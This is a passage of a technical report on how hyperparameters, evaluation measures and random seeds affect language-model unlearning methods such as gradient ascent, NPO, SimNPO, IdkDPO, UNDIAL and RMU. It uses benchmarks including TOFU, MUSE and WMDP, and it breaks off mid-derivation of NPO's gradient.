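# Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Language Model Unlearning Methods

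## Unlearning methods and the settings they leave open

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data, or of the knowledge a model drew from it, after training has ended. In a large language model, the target may be one person's biography, a copyrighted novel or a body of facts about dangerous pathogens, and the model should keep its other abilities. The methods treated here all use fine-tuning, which means they briefly continue the model's training with an objective that favors forgetting. Each method has hyperparameters, which are values chosen before the run, such as the size of each change to the weights or the number of passes over the data. Hyperparameter sensitivity is the degree to which the outcome depends on these choices, and in unlearning the outcome can range from a model that has forgotten nothing to one that can no longer write a sentence.

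Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar Californian act, which require deletion of personal data on request. They also cite copyright, with the Harry Potter novels as the usual example, and the concern that a model might help someone overcome an obstacle to building a biological weapon.

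The most direct way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. The resulting retain model shows what perfect removal would look like. But retraining a large model is far too expensive, and removal requests keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people whose requests reach a company 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each, so the company cannot combine them into one retraining run. A short fine-tuning run is cheaper, but it is not guaranteed to end where retraining would have. It can leave the knowledge in place (under-unlearning), push the model further from the forgotten text than a model that never saw it (over-unlearning), or destroy the model's general ability (collapse).

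### The common objective

Most of these methods need two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples that keep the rest of its knowledge in place. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

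Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the set. The forget weight $\gamma$ and the retain weight $\alpha$ multiply the two losses. Only their ratio affects which $\theta$ minimizes the total loss, so many papers drop $\gamma$ and write $\lambda$ for $\alpha$. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. The loss is small when this probability is high.

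Unlearning methods differ mostly in their forget loss. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods into three families: those that drive the model's predictions away from what they were, those that disturb its internal representations, and those that train it to refuse. The grouping below is similar, but it widens the refusal family to include any method that gives the model something else to predict.

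The papers use different notation. Here $\gamma$ always means the forget weight, although two of the original papers use it for something else.

### Pushing the old answer away

Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training backwards. It raises the training loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

$$\ell_{\text{GA}}=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This quantity has no floor. A probability can go on shrinking indefinitely and its logarithm with it, so the objective contains no point at which the job is done. GradDiff (gradient difference) keeps the same forget loss and adds the retain term:

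$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

The retain loss can take different forms. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) also tried a version that penalizes the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the original and current models' predictions on the retain set.

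Negative preference optimization (NPO) came out of work on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the one that people preferred and lowering the other. Zhang and colleagues kept only the lowering half and treated every forget example as a rejected answer:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

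The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. (It is not the retain model, though both are sometimes called the "reference model".) In the second form, the ratio is 1 at the start because both models give the answer the same probability, so the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$. As the answer becomes less likely than it was before unlearning, the loss falls toward its lower bound of zero. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how soon an already forgotten example stops affecting the model's updates. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent.

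SimNPO removes the frozen copy. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected that distance from the original model is a poor guide to how much forgetting an example still needs. When they applied NPO to one of the TOFU tasks described below, the longer half of the answers reached a forget quality of 0.81 and the shorter half only 0.58. Their loss replaces the comparison with the answer's own probability, averaged over its length $|y|$ in tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes):

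$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\delta\right)$$

Raising the margin $\delta$, which Fan and colleagues write as $\gamma$ and leave at zero by default, means the probability must fall further before the loss levels off.

NPO and SimNPO remain in use as baselines, but implementations with the same name can have different objectives. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes SimNPO and describes it as having no explicit retain objective, whereas the original adds an $\alpha$-weighted retain loss. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code base for unlearning methods and benchmarks, note that the existing TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO also used different formulas. Settings copied from one paper into another's code may therefore have been chosen for a different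 loss.

### Supplying another answer

The methods so far tell the model what not to write and leave open what it should write instead. The simplest way to fill the gap is to train it on a refusal. Maini and colleagues paired each forget question with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and minimized the ordinary loss on those pairs:

$$\ell_{\text{IdkNLL}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)$$

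There is no ascent anywhere in this objective, and nothing in it directly lowers the probability of the old answer. IdkDPO does both jobs at once, with the full DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{IdkDPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely or the old answer becomes less likely. (In the appendix of Dorna and colleagues' paper, the first term has a minus sign before it, which would make the refusal less likely too.) Maini and colleagues tried a DPO objective and found it unstable.

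AltPO uses the same formula but replaces $y_{\text{idk}}$ with a plausible answer in which the facts are changed. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, have the model itself write this answer. They reason that a stock refusal is very different from anything the model would have said, so learning it takes larger changes to the weights than learning an invented but ordinary answer. They generate several alternatives per question because a model that has learned only one will repeat it with confidence. The number of alternatives is therefore another hyperparameter to choose.

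Self-distillation takes a gentler route. At each position in a text, a language model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. UNDIAL, the method of Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, takes the original model's scores, lowers the one for the token that should go, and trains the model to match the altered distribution:

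$$z_{\text{adj}}=z_{\text{orig}}-s\,e_{x_t},\qquad \ell_{\text{UNDIAL}}=\sum_t H\big(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{adj}}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

In this formula, $e_{x_t}$ picks out the target token, $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions agree, and $s$ is the strength of the reduction. (The strength is $\gamma$ in Dong and colleagues' paper and $\beta$ in OpenUnlearning; this report uses $s$ to avoid clashes with other notation.) Subtracting $s$ from the token's score divides its odds by $e^s$, which is about 20 when $s$ is 3 and about 22,000 when $s$ is 10. The target distribution is fixed during training, so the loss has a finite minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. The original loss has no retain term, but OpenUnlearning adds one.

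### Disturbing the representations

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output alone and works inside the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU with a forget loss that drags these activations toward a random point, and a retain loss that holds them where they were:

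$$\ell_f=\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\big\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad \ell_r=\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\big\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at a chosen layer $\ell$, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in each text. The direction $u$ is random and fixed for the run, and the steering coefficient $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. The intuition is that abnormally large activations in an early layer leave the later layers with input they cannot process.

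RMU requires more choices than its formula shows. The user has to choose the layer $\ell$ and which layers' weights to update; the original recipe updates only $\ell$ and the two layers before it. The user also has to choose the retain text. RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles than with harmless texts on the same subjects as the forget set, because the harmless texts tended to bring the unlearned knowledge back. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses RMU as a baseline, along with AdapRMU, a variant that derives $c$ from the size of the activations on the forget set.

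### The settings side by side

All of these methods have a learning rate (the size of each weight update), a number of epochs (passes over the forget set), a batch size and an optimizer. The table lists each method's additional settings. Its last column gives the values that Dorna and colleagues searched on a one-billion-parameter model, which are a fair guide to the usual orders of magnitude.

| Method | Settings of its own | Values searched in OpenUnlearning |
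|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | none; $\gamma$ only rescales the loss | not included in the search |
| GradDiff | $\gamma$, $\alpha$, kind of retain loss | learning rate 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵; $\alpha$ 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| NPO | $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ | learning rate 1, 2, 5 × 10⁻⁵; $\alpha$ 1, 2, 5; $\beta$ 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 |
| SimNPO | $\beta$, margin $\delta$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ | learning rate as for NPO; $\beta$ 3.5, 4.5; $\delta$ 0, 1; a further setting 0.125, 0.25 |
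| IdkNLL | $\gamma$, $\alpha$, wording of the refusals | as for GradDiff |
| IdkDPO | $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$, wording of the refusals | as for NPO |
| AltPO | $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$, number and source of alternative answers | as for NPO |
| UNDIAL | strength $s$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ | learning rate 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴; $\alpha$ 1, 2, 5; $s$ 3, 10, 30 |
| RMU | steering coefficient $c$, layer $\ell$, layers to train, $\alpha$ | learning rate as for NPO; $c$ 1, 10, 100; $\ell$ 6, 11, 16 |

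The "further setting" of SimNPO is probably the forget weight $\gamma$, which the printed grid labels as a second $\delta$. The $\beta$ values of NPO and SimNPO are on different scales because SimNPO divides $\beta$ by the length of the answer. For an answer of 40 tokens, a $\beta$ of 4.5 multiplies the log-probability by about 0.11, which is close to the factor in NPO.

### Benchmarks

Most of the sweeps in this field use the TOFU benchmark. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1, 5 or 10 percent, known as forget01, forget05 and forget10). Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data, and anyone can produce a true retain model by repeating the fine-tuning without the authors to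 be forgotten.

MUSE uses real text. One part uses BBC news articles published after August 2023, and the other uses the Harry Potter books, with pages from a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. MUSE tests whether the model still recites passages, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider could detect that it ever saw them. It also measures how useful the model remains and how large or repeated unlearning requests affect it.

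WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Unlearning starts from an ordinary released model, and the forget set consists of research papers or code documentation rather than the questions themselves. No retain model exists, because nobody has retrained such a model without the relevant science.

*RWKU* (2024) also starts from released models and uses 200 famous people from Wikipedia as unlearning targets. It tests forgetting with 13,131 probes, more than half of them adversarial, and uses another 11,379 probes to measure damage to neighboring knowledge.

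### Measures

The main score on TOFU is forget quality, which is based on a truth ratio for each forget question. The truth ratio compares the probabilities the model assigns to several wrong answers with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. For a question about an invented author's genre, for example, a wrong answer might be "romance" and the right one "historical fiction". Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retain model. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, and researchers commonly count anything above 0.05 as success. Over-unlearning and under-unlearning both lower the score because they move the distribution away from the retain model's.

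A p-value also depends on how many questions go into the test. In Mekala and colleagues' runs, a Llama 2 model without any unlearning had a forget quality of about 10⁻⁴ on forget01 and 10⁻²⁰ on forget10. Forget quality is therefore not comparable across splits, and a pass on forget01, which has only 40 questions, is weaker evidence than a pass on forget10.

Utility on TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with the generated answer (ROUGE) and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general facts. One low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, so a steep drop in utility can come from a single component. For example, eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.05 give 0.27, where a plain average would give 0.54. An intact Llama 2 model scores about 0.62, so a reported utility of 0.6 is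 close to undamaged.

Extraction strength can be computed without a retain model. The evaluator gives the model a longer and longer opening of the true answer until the model completes the rest word for word. The score is the share of the answer that the model completes, so a high score means the model still stores the text. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures on models whose knowledge they controlled and found extraction strength the most reliable overall.

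Membership-inference scores measure privacy. An attacker uses a statistic, such as the model's loss on a text, to try to tell forget-set examples from similar texts the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance. MUSE's version, PrivLeak, is the relative difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the retain model's. It is ideally zero, strongly negative for under-unlearning and strongly positive for over-unlearning. Dorna and colleagues combine four such attacks into a privacy score between 0 and 1 that is high when the unlearned model resembles the retain model. Since a real deployment has no retain model, they use these scores only for the final evaluation, not for tuning.

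For released models, researchers usually check utility with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. Most work on RMU reports accuracy on MMLU and WMDP. Both are multiple-choice tests, and Fan and colleagues showed in their 2025 comparison that such scores can look good even when the model's free-form answers have broken down.

### A typical run

The baseline run for TOFU in OpenUnlearning uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and makes ten passes over the forget set. It sets $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1 in methods that use them. The batch size is 32, and the optimizer is a memory-saving form of AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to its recent gradients. The original TOFU experiments differed mainly in stopping after five passes. Ten passes take roughly 125 weight updates for forget10, which has 400 question-answer pairs, and about a dozen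 for forget01. A run with the one-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of GPU memory. These values are meant for reproducing baselines and were not tuned for each method.

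## What it means for a method to be sensitive

Papers on unlearning often call a method "sensitive" or "brittle" without saying what they measured. Either word may mean that the method works only at a few values of a setting, or that even its best run is poor. These problems have different remedies. To tell them apart, readers need to know which scores count, what thresholds those scores must reach, and how the other settings are handled while one varies.

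### The working range

Take one hyperparameter and call its value $v$. Let $F(v)$ and $U(v)$ be the forget quality and the utility that a method reaches at that value, on average over random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples.) With thresholds $\tau_F$ and $\tau_U$, the working range is

$$W=\{\,v:\ F(v)\ge\tau_F\ \text{ and }\ U(v)\ge\tau_U\,\}$$

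A method is sensitive to a hyperparameter if the range of values that work is narrow compared with the values a user might reasonably try. For learning rates and loss weights, the natural measure of width is a ratio, so a method that works from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ has a working range of a factor of four.

The definition needs both thresholds because a ruined model can pass a test of forgetting. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, ran RMU on forget05 with five seeds. Every run passed on forget quality, with scores between 0.39 and 0.63, but had zero utility. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) likewise reports rising forget quality for most of its methods, although with three of them the model had collapsed into repeating the same tokens.

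A researcher who varies $v$ can keep the other hyperparameters fixed or retune them for each value of $v$. Retuning can widen the working range but not narrow it, because the fixed values remain among the candidates. Users can learn from the range with everything else fixed how much harm one wrong choice does, whereas the range with retuning shows only that some good combination exists at each value in it.

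*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a related definition of sensitivity: how much an algorithm's average score drops when it uses one setting for every environment instead of being tuned for each one. A method can be sensitive in this sense even if a wide range of settings works on any single dataset, because those settings may fail on new data.

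### Poor methods, trade-offs and real losses

A method can have a low best score without being sensitive to its hyperparameters. Block and colleagues searched over learning rates and epochs for gradient ascent on TOFU and kept the configuration with the highest forget quality. That configuration scored 0.000 on both forget05 and forget10 with all five seeds. The result is stable, and more careful tuning within that search would not have improved it.

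Changes in utility are harder to interpret, because a drop may or may not come with more forgetting. A run lies on the forget-utility frontier if no other run of the same method beats it on both scores. *EvoMU* (2026), which uses a language model to invent new unlearning losses, includes a grid of 48 SimNPO runs on forget10 as a baseline. Its forgetting score is one minus the probability of the forget answers. Three of the runs on the frontier have forgetting scores of 0.84, 0.91 and 0.95, with utilities of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58. The second run uses twice the forget weight of the first, and the third also uses a higher learning rate. These are different trade-offs between forgetting and utility, and the user has to choose among them.

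Another run in the same grid, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, reached a forgetting score of 0.53 and a utility of 0.55, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 for a run at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Here the run with the higher learning rate scored worse on both measures, so it is not on the frontier. A plot of utility alone would show a decline in both cases, so a sweep should report both scores for every run. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) compares whole methods by their frontiers, because picking one run per method requires a selection rule, and that rule can change the ranking.

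### Three ways to run a sweep

The cheapest design changes one setting at a time and leaves the rest at a default. With four settings and three values each, it takes nine runs. It can miss interactions, which are cases where the effect of one setting depends on another. The grid in *EvoMU* contains a clear example. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a forget weight of 0.125 and five epochs, SimNPO's forgetting score was 0.16. Doubling the learning rate alone raised it to 0.29, doubling the forget weight alone to 0.21, and doubling the epochs alone to 0.17. Adding up these gains predicts 0.35 for all three changes together, but the actual score was 0.56. Someone who varied one setting at a time would have concluded that the number of epochs hardly matters. Once the other two settings had doubled, the extra epochs raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56. (*EvoMU* describes the forget weight and the margin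 $\delta$ as settings of the retain term, but forgetting rises with both, as it should for the forget weight and the margin.)

A full grid runs every combination of values, so it captures interactions between settings, but each new setting multiplies the number of runs. Four settings with three values each take 81 runs. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a code base for models that handle both images and text, needed 27 runs each for NPO and RMU, with at most three values per setting, and 150 runs in total for its ten methods. A grid this coarse can miss the best value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a sweep with too few points misses the shape of the performance curve near its peak, which makes the algorithm look quite sensitive.

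Random search draws a new value for every setting in each run. Twenty-seven random runs try 27 different learning rates where the grid tries three, which helps when only one or two settings matter. But hardly any two runs differ in only one setting, so the effect of each setting has to be estimated statistically. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the final score. This correlation is high when raising a setting steadily improves the score, but it can be close to zero when the best value lies in the middle of the range. Measured sensitivity also depends on the range searched. Almost any method would look highly sensitive to the learning rate if the range were full of learning rates that work badly. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that its own sensitivity measure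 depends on the range, and it uses a search space that contains good values for all nine of its tasks.

### The Nullify sweep

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu et al., 2026) includes a sweep that shows how much results depend on these choices. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a correction to the activations in ten layers while the model reads a prompt. On questions about the forget set, the correction moves the activations away from the memorized answer and toward "I don't know". On other questions, a projection removes nearly all of the correction, which protects utility.

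The correction comes from a regression that penalizes large corrections, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty. It is unrelated to the retain weight. A separate number, the steering strength, multiplies the correction when the model is in use. The table gives the sweep over $\lambda$ for a Llama 2 model on forget05. The gap column is calculated from the forget quality using a formula explained below.

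| $\lambda$ | Best steering strength | Forget quality | Largest gap, in answers out of 200 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.000 | over 40 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.000 | over 40 | 0.585 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.068 | 26 | 0.606 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.866 | 12 | 0.621 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.628 | 15 | 0.623 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 0.965 | 10 | 0.622 |
| 30 | −2.5 | 0.545 | 16 | 0.623 |
| 50 | −2.0 | 0.466 | 17 | 0.627 |
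| 100 | −3.0 | 0.628 | 15 | 0.625 |
| 300 | −3.0 | 0.142 | 23 | 0.628 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05 for forget quality, eight of the ten values of $\lambda$ pass, ranging from 1 to 300. With a threshold of 0.5, five values pass, but 50 fails even though values on both sides of it pass. With a threshold of 0.9, only $\lambda=10$ passes. The same ten runs can therefore support the claim that Nullify tolerates a 300-fold change in $\lambda$ or that it works at only one value. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends 0.05 as the accepted standard in hypothesis testing, but adds that its justification depends on the context.

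The two ends of the sweep also fail in different ways. At 0.3 and 0.5, forget quality and utility are both lower than at 10, so these runs are off the frontier. Above 10, forget quality declines while utility rises slightly, from 0.622 to 0.628. This is formally a trade-off, but hardly anyone would give up so much forget quality to gain 0.006 in utility.

The table also understates the method's dependence on $\lambda$. According to the paper's text, the other settings stayed at their standard values, with a steering strength of −2.0. Yet the table lists a "best" strength for each $\lambda$, the one with the highest forget quality, and it varies from −1.5 to −3.0. This variation makes sense because a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the correction and a larger multiplier restores it. The sweep therefore shows which values of $\lambda$ work when the strength is retuned for each one. A user who kept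 the strength at −2.0 and raised $\lambda$ to 100 could do no better than the 0.628 in the table and might do much worse. The table may also overstate the dependence at low $\lambda$. The five lowest values of $\lambda$ all have a best strength of −1.5 and the two highest have −3.0, which suggests that the search over strengths ended at those points. If it did, a gentler strength might have worked at 0.3 and 0.5.

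Zhai and colleagues also varied only the strength, with $\lambda$ fixed at 10. For strengths between −1.6 and −2.5, forget quality stayed above 0.5 and utility stayed between 0.607 and 0.625.

### Why a p-value exaggerates small differences

Much of the movement in the forget-quality column comes from the measure. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the truth ratios of both models and asks, for each possible cutoff, what share of each model's answers falls below it. The largest difference between the two shares is the gap $D$. If each model answers $n$ questions, the p-value is approximately

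$$p=2\sum_{j\ge1}(-1)^{j-1}e^{-j^2nD^2}\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The short form on the right holds for small p-values but not for those near 1. Because $p$ depends exponentially on the square of the gap $D$, a modest change in $D$ can produce a large change in $p$. On forget05, where $n$ is 200, a gap of 10 answers gives a p-value of 0.965, a gap of 16 gives 0.545, and a gap of 28 gives 0.04, which fails. The drop from 0.965 to 0.545 between $\lambda=10$ and $\lambda=30$ therefore comes from the gap widening by six answers out of 200.

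The number of questions is also in the exponent, so forget quality scores on different splits are not comparable. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline that adds an instruction to refuse whenever a question concerns the forget set. Its scores for removing memorized answers were almost the same on forget01 and forget05, at 0.13 and 0.14, but its forget quality was 3 × 10⁻³ on forget01 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ on forget05. The formula gives a gap of about 0.40 in both cases, so the difference of eleven orders of magnitude comes from the number of questions, which was 40 for forget01 and 200 for forget05.

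P-values are also a poor way to rank runs that pass. If two models had identical distributions of truth ratios and the samples were independent, the p-value would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so half of all perfect runs would score below 0.5. On TOFU the samples are not independent, because both models answer the same questions. This should raise the scores of good runs, but a run that scores 0.9 still has not clearly forgotten better than one that scores 0.5.

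Some researchers have moved away from the measure for these reasons. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark with images and text, found that the p-value does not change steadily as two distributions drift apart, and uses the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because its values were often too low to allow a clear comparison.

### How far the seed moves the result

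Even a perfect measure would vary from run to run. Chance enters an unlearning experiment twice, first when someone trains the original model and again during unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, separated the two sources. If a researcher trains $I$ models with different seeds and unlearns each one $J$ times, the variance of the average score is

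$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{IJ}$$

Most studies start from one trained model, so $I$ is 1. More unlearning runs then shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated both terms with 75 small image classifiers and ten unlearning runs from each. One method they tested was Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set. When the task was to forget a subclass of images, training contributed 7.6 squared percentage points to the variance of Bad Teacher's forget-set accuracy, and unlearning contributed 12.0. The average of ten unlearning runs from a single model would therefore have a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points. Using one run from each of ten models would reduce that to 1.4 points with the same amount of unlearning.

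Repeated runs on the same model are most misleading for methods that have no randomness of their own. A deterministic version of selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, gave the same result on every repeat, but its forget-set accuracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points across training seeds. Lanyon and colleagues had not tuned this version, so a better setting might be steadier. Nullify computes its correction in one step, so repeating its sweep on the same model would show no spread, and a user could not infer from this how it would perform on another copy of the model.

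For language models, they ran a smaller experiment on forget01, training five one-billion-parameter Llama models with different seeds and running each OpenUnlearning method once on each model. They published the results as a plot and described individual runs of gradient ascent as "spanning nearly the full range of possible outcomes" on both utility and forget quality. Part of the spread in forget quality reflects the small test. With 40 questions, widening the gap from 4 answers to 12 lowers the p-value from 0.99 to 0.05. Utility also varied widely, although it isn't subject to this effect. Because each method was run only once per model, the results can't be used to determine how much of the variation came from training and how much from unlearning.

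Block and colleagues give exact figures for the unlearning seed alone. They tuned each method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran the chosen settings with five seeds. The gaps in the table again follow from the p-values.

| Method and split | Forget quality, lowest to highest | Largest gap, in answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, forget05 | 0.628 to 0.965 | 10 to 15 of 200 | 0.587 to 0.672 |
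| SimNPO, forget05 | 0.394 to 0.988 | 9 to 18 of 200 | 0.617 to 0.689 |
| IdkDPO, forget05 | 0.221 to 0.924 | 11 to 21 of 200 | 0.532 to 0.552 |
| NPO, forget10 | 0.065 to 0.367 | 26 to 37 of 400 | 0.486 to 0.506 |
| SimNPO, forget10 | 0.003 to 0.967 | 14 to 51 of 400 | 0.643 to 0.671 |

SimNPO's score on forget10 fell from near-perfect to a clear failure without any change in its settings. The p-value accounts for only part of the drop, because the gap itself more than tripled.

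Other scores vary less. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which studies a different type of language model, reports standard deviations below 0.02 for word overlap on TOFU's forget and retain sets over three seeds. In *EvoMU*, five complete searches ended with five different losses, yet extraction strength stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 and utility between 0.61 and 0.65. Those forgetting scores are close to their limit, so they have little room to vary. Variation also depends on the method. In the three-seed comparison on TOFU in *H2DF* (2026), GradDiff was stable, while gradient ascent varied far more.

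### When a difference between two settings is real

These spreads allow a rough test of whether two settings differ. If a score has standard deviation $s$ across seeds and a researcher runs each setting with $J$ seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/J}$. A difference of less than about twice that could easily be chance.

On forget05, the five runs in Block and colleagues' data give an $s$ of about 2 answers for NPO, 3.5 for SimNPO and 4 for IdkDPO. Two single runs should therefore differ by at least 5 to 12 answers, depending on the method, before anyone attributes the difference to the setting. With five seeds per setting, a difference of 2 to 5 answers is enough. For utility, $s$ lies between 0.01 and 0.04, so two single runs need to differ by 0.03 to 0.10. An $s$ from five runs is a rough estimate, and it does not include variation from the training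 seed.

By this standard, single runs of Nullify cannot establish that any value from $\lambda=3$ to $\lambda=100$ is better than another, because the gap stays between 10 and 17 answers. At 1 and 300 the gap is 16 and 13 answers wider than at the best value, which is probably a real decline, and below 1 the method fails. The working range of $\lambda$ therefore spans a factor of about 30 when the steering strength is retuned for each value. This estimate relies on noise measured in other methods, since nobody has published the spread of Nullify across training seeds.

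Reporting only the best run biases results upward. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the best of five seeds for its own method and for AltPO in one of its comparisons. For SimNPO on forget10, that practice would mean reporting 0.97 instead of the average of 0.54. The best score in a hyperparameter sweep has the same bias when each setting is run only once, because the top setting wins partly by luck. Rerunning that setting with new seeds removes the bias.

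Few studies have enough runs to separate the effects of hyperparameter settings from those of random seeds. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) does, testing 100 configurations of each method with five seeds per configuration. If each run took 15 minutes, the time OpenUnlearning needs for a one-billion-parameter model, those 500 runs would take 125 hours per method.

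## The shape of the forgetting loss

A forgetting loss determines how strongly each forget example affects the model's weights, and whether that influence fades once the model has forgotten the example. With gradient ascent it does not fade. Most later losses add a parameter that controls the fading. In NPO and SimNPO this is the inverse temperature β, and in the token-weighting methods WGA and SatImp it is an exponent. UNDIAL instead gives the model a fixed distribution to match.

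### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token of a forget answer. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$. This is 0.01 for a memorized token with $p=0.99$, 0.5 when $p$ has fallen to 0.5, and 0.99 when $p$ has fallen to 0.01. The gradient on the logit is therefore smallest for memorized text and largest for text the model already gives low probability. Ordinary training has the same factor, but there $p$ rises toward 1, so the gradient shrinks toward zero.

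In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth weight update on forget01, with or without a retain loss, and then declined drastically. On forget05 and forget10, it peaked below 0.05 before falling to tiny values. Stopping early would help, but they found that the right time to stop varied between cases with no discernible pattern.

### The gradient of NPO

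NPO's remedy is easiest to see in its gradient. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in the answer's log-probability since the start of unlearning:

$$\Delta=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The NPO loss for one example is then a function of $\Delta$ alone:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right)$$

Differentiating with the chain rule, and using $\nabla_\theta\Delta=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ because the reference model is frozen, gives

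$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{-2e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}\,\nabla_\theta\Delta=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

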